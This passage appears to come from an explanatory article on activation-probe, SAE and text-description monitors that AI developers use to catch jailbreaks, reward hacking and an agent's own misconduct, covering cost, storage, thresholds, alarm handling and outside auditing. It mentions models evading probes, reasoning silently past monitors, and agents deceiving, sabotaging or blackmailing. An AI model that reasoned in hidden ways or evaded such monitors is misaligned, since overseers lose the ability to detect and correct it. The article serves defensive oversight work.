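Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. The combined monitor accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. In one test, it sent only 8% of prompts to Flash. Unlike Anthropic's system, this one can make the final decision to flag a prompt based on the probe's score alone.

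These methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that both companies' systems address misuse by people but not a model that learns during training to evade a probe.

### Watching a company's own agents

OpenAI uses activation monitoring to look for misconduct by the model itself. In September 2026, the company was still investigating the method. By the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system. The higher layers are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response.

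According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough?*, OpenAI's activation classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass on anything suspicious. These probes therefore do much the same job as Anthropic's and Google's. Their task is harder, though, because a company can train a jailbreak classifier on thousands of recorded attacks but probably has far fewer confirmed examples of its own agents breaking the rules.

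Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking in Kimi K3 and other open models also use plain probes, and the company promotes them partly for their low cost. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. At only 2,000 tokens each, those would contain nearly a trillion tokens. Goodfire considers running a second language model too slow and expensive at this scale.

Goodfire suggests using a monitor's alarms during training to pause a run, or to find impossible tasks and faulty tests that encourage cheating. A developer could then fix the tasks and tests before training continues. This approach should put less pressure on the model to evade the monitor than penalising the model for every alarm.

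### Text descriptions at Anthropic

Anthropic has taken a different approach for some newer monitors. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools that translate activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The natural language autoencoder is one such tool. Anthropic does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These monitors are being built partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As this ability improves, a monitor of written reasoning could miss more, so a second monitor may be worth running even if it is unreliable.

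Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, suit monitoring because nobody has to name the problem in advance. A description might mention blackmail, for example, which a probe for reward hacking isn't built to detect. But these autoencoders take a lot of compute to run and their descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic would probably use them only on passages already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

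SAEs now seem to have a supporting role in Anthropic's research. For years, the interpretability team's main aim was to break models down into understandable parts, and SAEs were its best-known method. Lindsey says the team has moved towards work likely to affect safety within 18 months. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still included work on turn-averaged SAEs, with an introduction that calls SAEs a "valuable tool". Anthropic's researchers had also used SAE features to check a natural language autoencoder's output about Claude Opus 4.6.

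Those uses help people who are studying a model, and they don't require an SAE to run on live traffic.

### Saving activations

A live monitor can score an activation in memory and then discard it, but searching past traffic for a new problem requires stored data. For a service that processes a billion tokens a day, storing raw activations of 4,096 entries from one layer would take about 8.2 terabytes a day. Storing 64 active SAE features per token would take about 0.4 terabytes a day, and storing one probe score per token would take 2 gigabytes.

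The score is the smallest record to save, but it covers only what the probe was trained to detect. Saving raw activations is even less practical for a probe like Anthropic's, which uses every layer. In a model with 32 layers, they would take up about 260 terabytes a day.

A company can save the transcripts instead of the activations, and recompute the activations when it needs them. It then has to keep a working copy of every model version it may want to investigate, and pay to run the transcripts again.

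Saved activations also need the same protection as users' messages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their natural language autoencoders could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. Deleting names from a transcript would not remove such information from activations already saved.

### Updating the model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer who updates the model has to retrain the probe or test whether it still works. The labelled examples can be reused, which makes retraining less work. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of their training exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. Kramár and colleagues found that results vary considerably with the random starting weights, especially for nonlinear probes, so they recommend training many probes and keeping the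 one that does best on validation data.

Using an SAE on the serving model adds work, because the developer may have to train and label a new dictionary before retraining the classifier. An alarm that relied on feature 16,204 in the old dictionary would not work with the new one, where that number could refer to an unrelated feature, such as one for train timetables.

Rakuten's monitor reads the activations of a sidecar, a separate model from the one behind its agents. The company can therefore change the agents' model as often as it likes without retraining the SAE, as long as customers' messages stay much the same. But the monitor can't observe the agent's own state, so a company that wants to detect its agent's deception can't use this approach.

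### Setting thresholds

A threshold chosen on test data may produce a different rate of alarms after deployment. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but another company's traffic could just as easily contain more difficult cases than WildChat and push the rate above it.

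Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to minimise a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary use. They took the test data from different sources than the validation data, so that a threshold could not do well just by fitting the validation set. This is especially important in cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or an attacker.

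Text length can also affect a threshold. Goodfire notes that activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can change a probe's scores even when the content is similar. For its tests, Goodfire therefore split messages into sections of 128 tokens that overlapped by 32 tokens, so that an address on a boundary would appear whole in one of them. This works for addresses, but a plan that an agent carries out over several hours would not fit into 128 tokens.

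### Handling alarms

Because real problems are rare, even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms, and checking them costs money. If a company runs ten million agent exchanges a day and its probe flags 1% of them, a language model would have to review 100,000 exchanges. If the model referred 1% of those to human reviewers, they would have 1,000 cases to read each day. A third automated stage, like the ones in OpenAI's system, could reduce that number.

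Each stage can also miss real incidents. If the probe catches 90% of serious incidents, and the reviewing model and a third stage each recognise 90% of those passed to them, about 73% reach a person. The later stages cannot recover anything the probe missed. Companies therefore have good reason to set the probe's threshold low, but this sends more cases to the reviewing model, so it is practical only if that model isn't too expensive to run.

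How quickly a monitor must respond depends on the problem. Anthropic's jailbreak system has to stop an answer while Claude is writing it, since a user can copy dangerous instructions as soon as they appear. A slower check is usually enough for a reward hack in a training run. A monitor has to respond quickly if an agent has started to break into another company's computers, even though a person may need more than the monitor's score to decide whether to shut the agent down.

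### Access for outsiders

Outsiders can test a misuse monitor without seeing any activations, because an attack that produces a detailed answer has got past the defences, whatever method those defences use. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI all attacked versions of Anthropic's system, as did people recruited through a bounty program.

Testing a monitor for deception or sabotage is harder, because the auditor needs to know when the model misbehaved and whether the monitor flagged it. For a closed model, only the company can supply the monitor's results.

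The company could let auditors test its monitor without handing over the model's weights. For example, auditors could submit transcripts, including some with known misconduct, and receive the monitor's score for each token. They could then measure recall and false alarms themselves, on cases the company had not chosen. METR and Redwood Research had no such access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.
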